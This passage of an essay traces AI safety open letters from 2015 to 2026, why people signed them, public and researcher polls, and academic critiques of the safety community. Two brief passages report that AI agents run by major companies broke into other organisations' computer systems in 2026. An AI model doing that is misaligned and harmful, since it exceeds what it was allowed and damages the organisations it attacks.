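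These readings are compatible, because the founders were afraid of a competitor winning. Good and Bostrom had worried about a machine that nobody could control, while the founders wrote mostly about who would control it. Musk compared DeepMind's approach to the ring of power in Tolkien. Earlier writers had helped persuade Altman that human survival was at stake, and had probably reinforced Musk's view that it was. But the founders decided on their own to build the technology before Google did, and Bostrom had warned that such competition would tempt builders to neglect safety.

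### A contested example

OpenAI gave the safety community money, jobs and access to advanced systems. Amodei went to work there, and Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Zico Kolter, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, testified that about 200 people at the company worked on safety. If general AI was coming anyway, as Altman believed, it was arguably better that some of the people building it took the danger seriously.

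One objection to founding a safer laboratory is that the same reasoning justifies every new competitor. Musk and Altman started OpenAI because they distrusted Google. Former OpenAI leaders then founded Anthropic. *"They stole a charity." "He didn't get his way."*, in The Next Web, describes their reasons as the same safety concerns that Musk took to court. Musk started xAI, and admitted on the stand that it posed the same safety risk he saw in any for-profit AI company. Each founder could claim to be more careful than the last, but together they added three well-funded laboratories to the race. Musk had seen this possibility in April 2016, when he asked the head of the chipmaker Nvidia for a supercomputer to develop safe AI and hoped he was not "paving the road to hell with good intentions".

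Some critics defend OpenAI's founding but not what followed. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, whose signatories include former employees, Hinton and Stuart Russell, describes OpenAI's creation as an attempt to solve the problem of profit-driven development. On this view, the non-profit structure was itself a safety measure, and weakening it removed much of the reason for having another laboratory. At least one safety funder, Karnofsky, may have tried to protect that structure. Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis told him in a September 2017 message that Altman had said Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan for a for-profit company and might give more if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. This account of Karnofsky's views is second-hand, and OpenAI still created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019.

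## Interviews, polls and later letters, 2023 to 2026

Nobody systematically interviewed the people who signed the January 2015 letter, so their reasons are known only from scattered remarks like Selman's. Signers' reasons are better documented for later letters. Two students questioned signatories of a March 2023 letter within weeks of its release, and in 2026 dozens of people published comments beside a statement they had signed.

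### A pause and a sentence

The Future of Life Institute dated its next famous letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter described AI companies as locked in an "out-of-control race" and called on them to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. The institute's 2015 letter had asked for more research without asking anyone to stop existing work, whereas this one asked a handful of identifiable companies to stop a specific activity.

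"Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It also asked about propaganda and job losses in the same paragraph, so a person could have signed over any one of these concerns. Musk signed about two weeks after incorporating xAI, a company that would need to train large models of its own. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign.

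All three signed the next statement, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It was a single sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, signed with the executives. The statement is almost entirely about extinction, a word the 2015 drafters had avoided, but it contains almost no request. A government could make the risk a global priority by signing a treaty or by holding a conference, and no company had to change its plans.

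### Why people signed the pause letter

For *Why They're Worried*, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, who were taking a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), e-mailed the first hundred signatories of the pause letter with public e-mail addresses. They also wrote to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, because they expected them to open a message from an MIT address. They sent 143 e-mails and received 37 contributions, some through online forms. They spoke to 21 people.

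Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. A large majority also did not believe the letter's apocalyptic scenario. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

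These signatories wanted the letter to get attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, hoped to reach regulators, without whom he thought a thousand signatures would achieve nothing. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies a justification for being cautious. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Baeza-Yates disliked the text but signed partly because he expected the prominent names already on it to make an impact.

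Their worries were mostly about the present or near future. Vardi expected more and better phishing e-mails. Others feared propaganda, voice-cloning fraud, unemployment or people's attachment to chatbots. A few shared the letter's main concern, among them the programmer James Koppel, who said he would do a lot to convince even one person to take AI risks more seriously.

About a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec wrote to contributed, and by their count more than 50,000 had signed. Signatories with reservations may have been the most eager to explain themselves, especially after weeks of press coverage about doomsday, which would make signatories look more doubtful than they were. "Almost none" is also an impression rather than a count. But the institute had personally recruited hundreds of researchers and industry figures before publication, and the interviewees came largely from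 the early names that gave the letter its credibility. The interviewees also approved how the paper represented them. The study cannot show what proportion of all signatories believed the letter, but it establishes that respected experts signed a text they largely rejected.

### Common knowledge

In a short preface, the Center for AI Safety wrote that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It intended its one-sentence statement to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously.

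In philosophy and game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose ten researchers in a department all worry about extinction, and each thinks the other nine would laugh. If a confidential poll revealed their worry but nobody published the result, all ten would stay silent. If they sign a public list, each learns that the others are worried, and each knows that the others have learned it too. The fear of looking unserious that Karnofsky's contacts in machine learning had described to him was a problem of this kind.

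The May statement suited this purpose because it was one short sentence that made only one claim. Vardi could reject nearly every line of the pause letter and still find a reason to sign it. A signature on the May statement is better evidence that the person accepted its claim, though "risk" could still mean anything from a 0.1% to a 50% chance.

Fifteen weeks later, on 13 September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen read the whole sentence to the European Parliament in her annual State of the Union speech. She attributed it to leading AI developers, academics and experts. Few of the texts from before 2015 can be traced so clearly into politics. If ridicule had been keeping people quiet, her quoting experts on human extinction without embarrassment was a sign that it had faded.

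The speech is much weaker evidence of an effect on policy. The Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before either letter, and von der Leyen presented it as a model for the world. Her suggestion of an international panel on AI, like the one on climate change, did fit the warning. But she also planned to speed up AI development by offering European start-ups time on public supercomputers to train their models.

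### The charge of diversion

The pause letter's first footnote cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* next to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on that paper replied within days that AI was already causing harm through the conduct of companies, which exploited workers, took data and concentrated power. They argued that talk of future digital minds drew attention away from these harms.

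Others made the same complaint about the wider campaign. A *Nature* editorial, as summarised by Semafor, argued that biased decisions and lost jobs deserved attention ahead of any threat to humanity's existence. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported critics' view that effective altruism's interest in speculative futures distracts from work on discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

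Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this charge. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, published in 2025, they showed some people headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat and others headlines about its present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern.

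The headline experiment is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed supply of worry. It is less useful for judging the critics' more practical point about legislators' limited time and funders' limited budgets, because it cannot show what a parliamentary committee would have discussed instead of extinction.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, answered that societies can manage several risks at once and should take a "yes/and" attitude. The interviews partly support him, since many signatories of the pause letter cared most about the harms the critics described and used the letter to draw attention to them. But the public knew the signatories as people who feared a machine takeover, and few newspaper readers would have guessed that Vardi, for example, was thinking about phishing. So the critics were probably wrong about what most people worry about, but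 right that a letter about extinction can hide its signatories' other concerns.

### What the public supports

Letters like these often claim to speak for a worried public. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026. In each, a majority of Americans thought AI was moving too fast or wanted companies to slow down or stop.

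| Pollster, dates in 2026 | Sample | Question, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop, slow down, keep going or speed up? ("Stop" and "slow down" both applied "until their safety can be evaluated") | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
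| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

The September polls by CBS and Quinnipiac show how much wording matters. They took place about a week apart and offered similar options, yet 55 per cent favoured stopping or slowing down in the CBS poll and 77 per cent in the Quinnipiac poll. Their margins of error, 2.5 and 3.5 points, are too small to explain the gap. Quinnipiac gave a reason to stop and a condition for starting again, and many people who would not choose a bare "stop" may have accepted one that sounded temporary. Support also varied by party, with 68 per cent of Democrats in the CBS poll wanting to slow down or stop, compared with 41 per cent of Republicans.

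None of these questions mentioned extinction or superintelligence, so a respondent who feared losing a job could give the same answer as one who feared either of those. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise both protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, so most people evidently see no need to choose between the two.

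The polls also don't show that the letters produced these majorities. By September, as Hendrix notes, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems, and those incidents were in the news. The January poll had already found a majority of 59 per cent, but it asked about the use of AI, not its development, so comparing it with the later figures does not measure a change of opinion.

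### From scientists to unions and churches

In September 2024, three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed a letter with a dozen other scientists. They warned that malicious use of AI or a loss of human control over it could be catastrophic "for all of humanity", and urged governments to cooperate on safeguards (Fortune, 2024). The letter was a conventional appeal from experts to governments, very unlike the two statements that followed.

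On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Unlike the six-month pause, the ban had no fixed end date. It was closer to Joy's relinquishment than anything the institute had asked for since the weapons letter of July 2015. The requirement for public buy-in, which would let the public block development, was also new; in January 2015 the institute had sought the approval of AI researchers.

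*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026 to keep "humans in charge" of AI, went further in this direction. More than forty organisations endorsed it, and only a minority were AI safety groups. The endorsers included the teachers' union, the actors' union, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which works on online abuse and disinformation, also endorsed it, as did the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group Pause AI.

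Groups that work on present harms chose to campaign with people who fear extinction, which counts against the strongest version of the charge that talk of extinction diverts attention from those harms. But an organisation's endorsement is even weaker evidence of private belief than a person's signature. A union's leaders may have joined to protect jobs, and most of its members may not have thought about superintelligence.

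### The companies' own employees

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that their firms might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anybody's ability to understand or control them. Fortune (2026) reported that a central concern was this process combined with misalignment, which might stay hidden until a system had more autonomy. Good had described AI accelerating its own development in 1965, and Bostrom had made the risk of hidden misalignment familiar in 2014.

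The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. Like the 2015 drafters, they made a request that people with quite different views could accept, and the signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to Thinking Machines, said he signed to help "establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The Center for AI Safety had earlier sought to establish common knowledge of fears about AI, and this request extended that purpose to a remedy.

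The comments show the same variety of motives that Struckman and Kupiec had found. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said people had to coordinate to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google worried about the lack of assurances that the technology would serve the public interest. Christian Ryan, a foreign national at Anthropic, thought American support for the effort was essential to the liberties of the free world. But only 76 of the 1,171 left a comment, and people with strong views were presumably the most likely to do so.

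The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, when it had 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Nearly a quarter had withheld their names from a statement that the chief executive of Anthropic had signed. Anonymous signatures help show how common a concern is, but they do little to reassure others who are afraid to speak.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a social media thread, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026). He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and wrote that AI developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he heard the same people express fear.

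Several of those people publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Drake Thomas, another employee, offered to give up all his shares for a one per cent better chance of survival. Paul Christiano, who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Amodei and others, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported that Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee the same week.

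Coxon gave up a job to say this, so his sincerity is easier to trust than a signatory's. His statement is still evidence mainly of his own views, because Zeteo was compiling a list of researchers who sounded the alarm. Colleagues who disagreed had less reason to reply and would not have been included.

Coxon's claim drew wide attention even though the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all signed a sentence about extinction three years earlier, in 2023, and the president of the European Commission had read it out. A single post in his thread had 24 million views within two days, and Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, credited the resignation with drawing public attention to AI safety. The 2023 sentence had apparently not made the executives' concern common knowledge, most likely because many people had never believed them. Coxon insisted that the fear was "not a marketing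 stunt", and Thomas felt he had to say much the same. A public list can show experts what other experts think, but it does not persuade outsiders who suspect the signatories of selling something.

Amodei called for a more moderate pace, but the US government was unmoved. Hendrix quotes President Trump's reply that "whoever wins AI, wins". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports the Treasury's answer that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Vinge had predicted this response in 1993. Olson's *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (2026) reports that by the end of September a group of AI pioneers and executives was warning of an "intelligence explosion". The AAAI panel had been sceptical in 2009 that one would ever happen.

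### Polls of researchers

Surveys are a better guide than threads to how widespread such views are, but their questions differ so much that the results are hard to compare. Tech Brew (2025) described a University College London survey that 4,260 AI researchers answered in summer 2024. Some 54 per cent saw more benefits than risks in AI, and only 9 per cent saw more risks. AI Impacts, which had received one of the small grants of 2015, asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and half answered 5 per cent or more. Tom Dietterich, the former AAAI president who had been at Puerto Rico, objected to the way that survey framed its questions. The two results are compatible, because a person can expect AI to do far more good than harm and still see a 5 per cent chance of disaster.

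Researchers' views on a slowdown may have changed. A survey for AAAI's 2025 report on the future of AI research found 70 per cent opposed to pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, according to The Decoder. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions. "Slowing" is milder than "pausing", and "frontier development" covers much less than "research", so a researcher could have given both answers without a change of mind. The events of 2026 would explain a shift in opinion, but only putting the same question to similar samples could show how many researchers changed their views.

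### Back to the 2015 signatures

The finding that applies most safely to the 2015 letter is that signing a letter did not necessarily mean agreeing with it. Some experts signed the pause letter while rejecting its request, its reasons or most of its lines. The 2015 letter was much milder, so a researcher needed to believe even less to sign it. The Future of Life Institute approached well-placed people before the public saw either letter, so the first names on both partly show whom the institute could reach.

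The 2023 interviewees signed because they wanted to alert regulators and the public during a commercial race. But no such race was in the news in January 2015, and Selman said he had wanted to calm people down.

Coxon's claim that insiders fear more than they admit fits some of the organisers of the 2015 letter, whose talk of extinction did not appear in it. There is no sign that the claim applies to ordinary signatories. Most of the AAAI fellows in Etzioni's poll thought superintelligence was far off, and few people worry much about a machine they do not expect to see. The names of the 2015 signatories are still public, and somebody could write to them as Struckman and Kupiec did, though they would now be recalling a decision nearly twelve years old.

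## Academic studies of the community and its language

Most scholars of the AI safety community have studied how its members recruit, argue and write, and some have asked where their ideas came from. Few have asked how open letters affected AI safety.

### Forums, careers and prizes

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community develops and sustains itself. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed worked with several co-authors, lists the four kinds of activity they observed as AI forecasting, safety research, prize competitions, and community-building through career advice and web forums.

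"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024) concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety had merged into one epistemic community, whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. For instance, a career adviser might send a student to a forum whose posts teach the vocabulary and describe the open problems. A forecast of when advanced AI will arrive gives the student a reason to hurry. A good paper or prize entry on one of those problems may lead to a job, and the people who judge the work probably learned the subject in the same way.

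This account gives little role to letters and manifestos, which are not among the four activities. Its opening sketch of a student's career includes a book, but the student reads it with a group and then finds the forums. On this view, people join through a text when an organisation introduces them to it. Luke Muehlhauser fits this pattern, having found Good's 1965 paragraph on LessWrong, but Jaan Tallinn doesn't, because he read Yudkowsky alone for most of a year before meeting him.

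Ahmed and colleagues also studied a community that already had money. They attribute its move into the mainstream partly to the fortune that Sam Bankman-Fried committed in 2022, shortly before his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. In 2000 the Singularity Institute had two main donors, some web pages and a few mailing lists. There were far fewer ways to recruit people besides texts then, so the later pattern is weak evidence of how the community began.

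Other observers doubt that there is one community to describe. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, cites Ahmed and colleagues but thinks nobody can define the community's membership precisely. Its members range from AI engineers to law professors and have little in common besides their concerns. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports 17 interviews with safety experts, in which the interviewer found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the belief that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI.

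Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a much closer-knit group, whose researchers and funders live and work in a few neighbourhoods of London and the San Francisco Bay Area and are often friends or partners. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the criticism came from within that group.

These descriptions are compatible. Frazier included people in any profession who have specific and serious fears about AI, while Transformer covered professional safety researchers. These researchers can share offices, donors and methods and still disagree about what will happen. Ahmed and colleagues' description requires only shared values and ways of producing knowledge, so the interviews don't refute it.

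### Letters as bargaining

Letters have a much larger part in Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community*. He surveyed campaigns from 2013 to 2019 against autonomous weapons, for safe and ethical AI, and by employees against their own companies. He compared these campaigns with conditions for success that other scholars had identified in expert advice and labour disputes.

Experts are more persuasive when an issue is uncertain and in the news, when they have access to decision-makers, and when they agree with one another more than their opponents do. It also helps to have respected data and to get involved before politicians have settled the terms of the debate. Belfield thought AI researchers largely met these conditions and also had unusual power as workers. Demand for specialists exceeded supply, so even those with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a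 year. He therefore attributed AI researchers' success to "a coherent shared culture" and strong bargaining power.

The explanation best fits two cases from 2018, in which the signatories could withhold something the other side needed. In April about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's work for the US Department of Defense, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. Also in April, 50 researchers pledged to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, over a centre they believed was developing weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon promised not to work on autonomous weapons.

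The signatories of the January 2015 letter made no threats, so bargaining power explains little about it. Belfield calls the Puerto Rico conference a landmark and lists research groups that the AI community set up around that time. One, on fairness in machine learning, dates from December 2014, a month before the conference. The others came later, but that doesn't show that the conference or the letter caused them. Belfield also chose his cases to illustrate activism, including "some key successes". A test of whether letters work would need a fair sample of failures too. He does mention protests against contracts with US immigration agencies, whose results were less clear.

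Belfield worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which had helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference, and he disclosed that he was an associate fellow of another centre on his list. As an insider, he was well placed to know who lobbied whom, but he also had a reason to think the lobbying worked.

His argument helps explain why employees may have more influence over their companies than over governments. The 1,171 AI company employees who signed a statement in July 2026 were addressing the US government, which did not employ them, so a threat to resign would have had little effect.

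### The charge of eugenic ancestry

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres give a darker history. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means a modern vision of humanity merging with technology and spreading through space. Longtermism gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru and Torres coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series on twenty-first-century eugenics for the site.

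Their full paper appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute DAIR, describes the paper as explaining how general AI became a dominant goal. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind this goal come from "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". They also argue that eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build general AI, and that its members use the language of safety to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because people can test such systems for safety.

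Critics of the community trace the history of its ideas. They point to the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. They also point to Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which includes a short section on "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children and humanity will become less intelligent. Critics also cite a 1996 message to the Extropians list in which Bostrom used a racial slur and wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised for it in 2023.

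This evidence is uneven. The message shows that at least one founder of the field once expressed a view that eugenicists had held. The 2002 paper, one of the field's founding texts, includes an old eugenic worry, but Bostrom thought human evolution was too slow for it to matter, and his argument about AI doesn't depend on it. The connection between Huxley and the Extropians is even weaker if it rests on a shared word.

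The later part of the history is much better documented. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and two founders of the Singularity Institute took part in the mailing list of the Extropians, a movement that had made self-transformation one of its principles. Yudkowsky's early writings also support the claim that people who want to hurry towards superintelligence and people who fear it belong to one family, since he wanted to hurry towards it before he came to fear it.

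But people also came to fear AI by other routes, decades before there was an Extropian movement. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of "the dominance of the machine". I. J. Good had raised the possibility of extermination the year before.

Members of the movements Gebru and Torres describe object to being grouped together. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. In *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan argued that Torres had misunderstood the philosophies and taken thought experiments out of context. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing for a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, called the grouping a conspiracy theory that combines incompatible beliefs. The philosopher Seth Lazar found it "highly polemical" and thought it ignored other strands in the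 history of AI. Torres answered that being polemical was "in the eye of the beholder".

Globaia, which publishes a digest of the paper, adds that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. That answers Habryka, but it makes the claim harder to test. If an ideology can drive people who have never heard of it, their denials are no evidence against the claim, and the critic needs another way to show that the ideology affects what they do.

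A belief's origins also don't determine whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed the statistics of correlation partly to study heredity, and both were eugenicists, but nobody rejects correlation for that reason. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) makes a related distinction between a concept and a conception. Many people can accept the general idea of AI safety while rejecting one group's detailed version of it, just as they can value justice and disagree about what is just. The TESCREAL ideas belong to one conception of AI safety, which has its own view of general AI's place in history.

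Many signatories of the open letters never held that conception. Oren Etzioni signed in January 2015 while publicly dismissing fears of extermination, and the people interviewed about the 2023 pause letter mostly rejected its apocalyptic scenario. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the movement's founders, their history can't explain why such people signed.

### Race in conference papers

The field's intellectual ancestry could still influence which harms researchers study. In *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), Silva and Oduro try to measure this influence, building on the TESCREAL argument and the work of the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats the wealthy white man as if he stood for all humanity. They expected research on harm to Black people to remain outside AI safety, and they stated beforehand which results would prove them wrong.

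The researchers collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model sorted the papers by main subject, then coded the likely safety and ethics papers in more detail. That left 2,182 papers on safety and 4,226 on ethics. A second model repeated samples of the work. Where the two models disagreed, one researcher reviewed the label and upheld the original in 96 of 131 cases.

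About 11 per cent of the safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics abstracts. Eight safety papers mentioned race and none named Black communities. Safety researchers also relied heavily on automated measurements, and only about 1 per cent of their papers studied people.

Silva and Oduro took a narrow definition of safety from AI companies' own policies and assigned most research on social bias to ethics. They admit that this makes their finding that race research counts as ethics "partly true by construction", so they also checked the words the researchers themselves used. Researchers described racial harm in terms of safety in only three of 254 papers focused on race. In some of the others, researchers found that filters meant to make language models less toxic disadvantaged speakers of African American English, and they presented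 this as a question of ethics even though a safety measure caused the harm.

This is good evidence of a gap in the research but does little to explain it. Silva and Oduro did not code race in ordinary machine-learning papers, so their figures cannot be used to judge whether safety researchers neglect it more than other machine-learning researchers do. They also found only 28 safety papers mainly about controlling AI, deception by AI, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, fewer than would be expected if a belief in the apocalypse were guiding these researchers. Some of that work may have appeared elsewhere, since Transformer reports that many alignment researchers post on LessWrong and see little reason to write for conferences. The conference papers may therefore be least informative about the people the TESCREAL argument describes.

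### Truth, truthfulness and rightness

Westerstrand and colleagues examined the argument itself, using the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of honest discussion. In his account, a speaker who wants mutual understanding, rather than just to get their way, implicitly claims that the statement is true, that they mean it, and that it is right by the norms of the situation. Listeners can reject the statement if any of these claims fails.

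Westerstrand and colleagues applied these tests to the argument that people can, and perhaps inevitably will, build a machine more intelligent than themselves, and that it could wipe them out if they failed to control it. They chose their examples mostly from company leaders and the British government, and did not claim to have sampled the whole debate. They concluded that the argument at least partly fails all three tests.

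On truth, they objected to the idea that intelligence arises from matter alone. They compared this to explaining the 2008 financial crisis in terms of atoms, and argued that understanding comes from living in a body among other people, which a program that calculates probable words does not do. This may be a good argument about consciousness, but Bostrom's case depends only on a machine being good at achieving goals, whether or not it is conscious, and the 2015 letter defined intelligence in much the same way.

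They had a stronger case on truthfulness. Sam Altman warned of extinction while running a company that was trying to build the technology he was warning about, and he called for regulation while OpenAI lobbied to weaken parts of the European AI law. In September 2023 Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction to the United Nations and called it an "expert consensus", although it was only a list of signatures and other experts disagreed.

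Westerstrand and colleagues conceded that they could not know what speakers were thinking and that some people sincerely believed the warnings. The OpenAI e-mails released since then suggest that founders could be both frightened and competitive, so showing that a speaker has something to gain doesn't prove that the fear is fake.

The third test, rightness, concerns whose values the argument reflects. Westerstrand and colleagues thought it relied on Western individualism and longtermism, although AI also affects poorer countries. Their example was the low-paid workers in Kenya who labelled data for ChatGPT. This is a fair complaint about who makes the decisions and who is harmed, but it is less persuasive as an objection to worrying about extinction, which would also kill people in poorer countries.

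### Eighty-one papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) used a more systematic sample. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for work that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 records and removed 45 duplicates. They cut the remaining 188 to 110 after reading the abstracts, and to 81 after reading the full papers. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81 papers.

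Many of the papers treated AI as a rival to humans and judged it by its scores in games and tests. A considerable share linked loss of control to machines becoming conscious or self-aware, usually without explaining how that would happen. At that point the writers often switched from AI to general AI, which they did not define. Bareis and colleagues found that some papers showed an "almost messianic" confidence that conscious machines were only a matter of time.

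They also found precise numbers with little evidence to support them. One paper suggested that language agents could reduce the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05 per cent. Another argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make writers sound like experts and make their guesses look like measurements. Readers who are told that a measure would reduce a risk by a given percentage will feel that they ought to adopt it. Predictions of a sudden leap in AI add urgency by suggesting that there is little time to act.

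These habits are much older than the 81 papers, as Vinge's dates and Bostrom's probabilities show. Bareis and colleagues name Bostrom as a key reference in the papers they read, so the style and vocabulary of the early essays had evidently reached academic journals. But their search can't show how common this was, because "existential risk" is Bostrom's term and anyone using it was likely to cite him.

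The most serious omission was that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, data, investment and politics that AI depends on, or who owns AI companies. Among the exceptions, one writer argued that hardware improvement was slowing and that further progress would meet physical limits. Another compared uncontrolled AI to corporations, which already manipulate people for profit.

Bareis and colleagues concluded that these futures were closer to "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise. This conclusion goes further than their evidence. They accept that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, and showing that a writer ignored the supply of chips casts more doubt on the writer's predicted dates than on the argument that a capable machine might resist control.

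They also overstate the influence of existential risk on American policy, writing that Peter Thiel's and the investor Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice-President JD Vance helped to bring it to the centre of that policy. But Thiel has treated the risk as very distant, and in 2026 the Trump administration rejected calls to slow AI development.

### Criticisms overtaken by progress

AI has changed a great deal since these scholars gathered their material. Bareis and colleagues mention Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test whose name they thought implied a threat. When its makers introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 with access to tools. Writers who assumed that capability would rise may have argued badly, but it did rise, and physical limits have not yet stopped it.

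The criticism that loss of control is pure speculation has also weakened. Westerstrand and colleagues wrote that AI by itself could no more threaten humanity than any other material object. By September 2026, however, agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' computer systems, which other material objects do not do. These incidents came nowhere near causing extinction, but their effect on the organisations did not depend on whether the agents understood what they were doing.

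Several other criticisms are as strong as before. Better models do not make a probability of 0.05 per cent easier to check, and a high score on an exam does not show that a machine is conscious or would seize power. Companies still profit from the technology they warn about. The claim that their warnings are only marketing has been harder to maintain since Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

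Safety researchers also rarely check one another's work. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie coded ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the system in support of its main claim. Because the sample was so small, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28 per cent, and Navaie was the only coder. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their own limitations.

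### Who counts as the community

The scholars disagree partly because they studied different people.

| Study | People studied | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | People who recruit, train and do research in AI safety | Forums, career advice, forecasts, papers and prizes |
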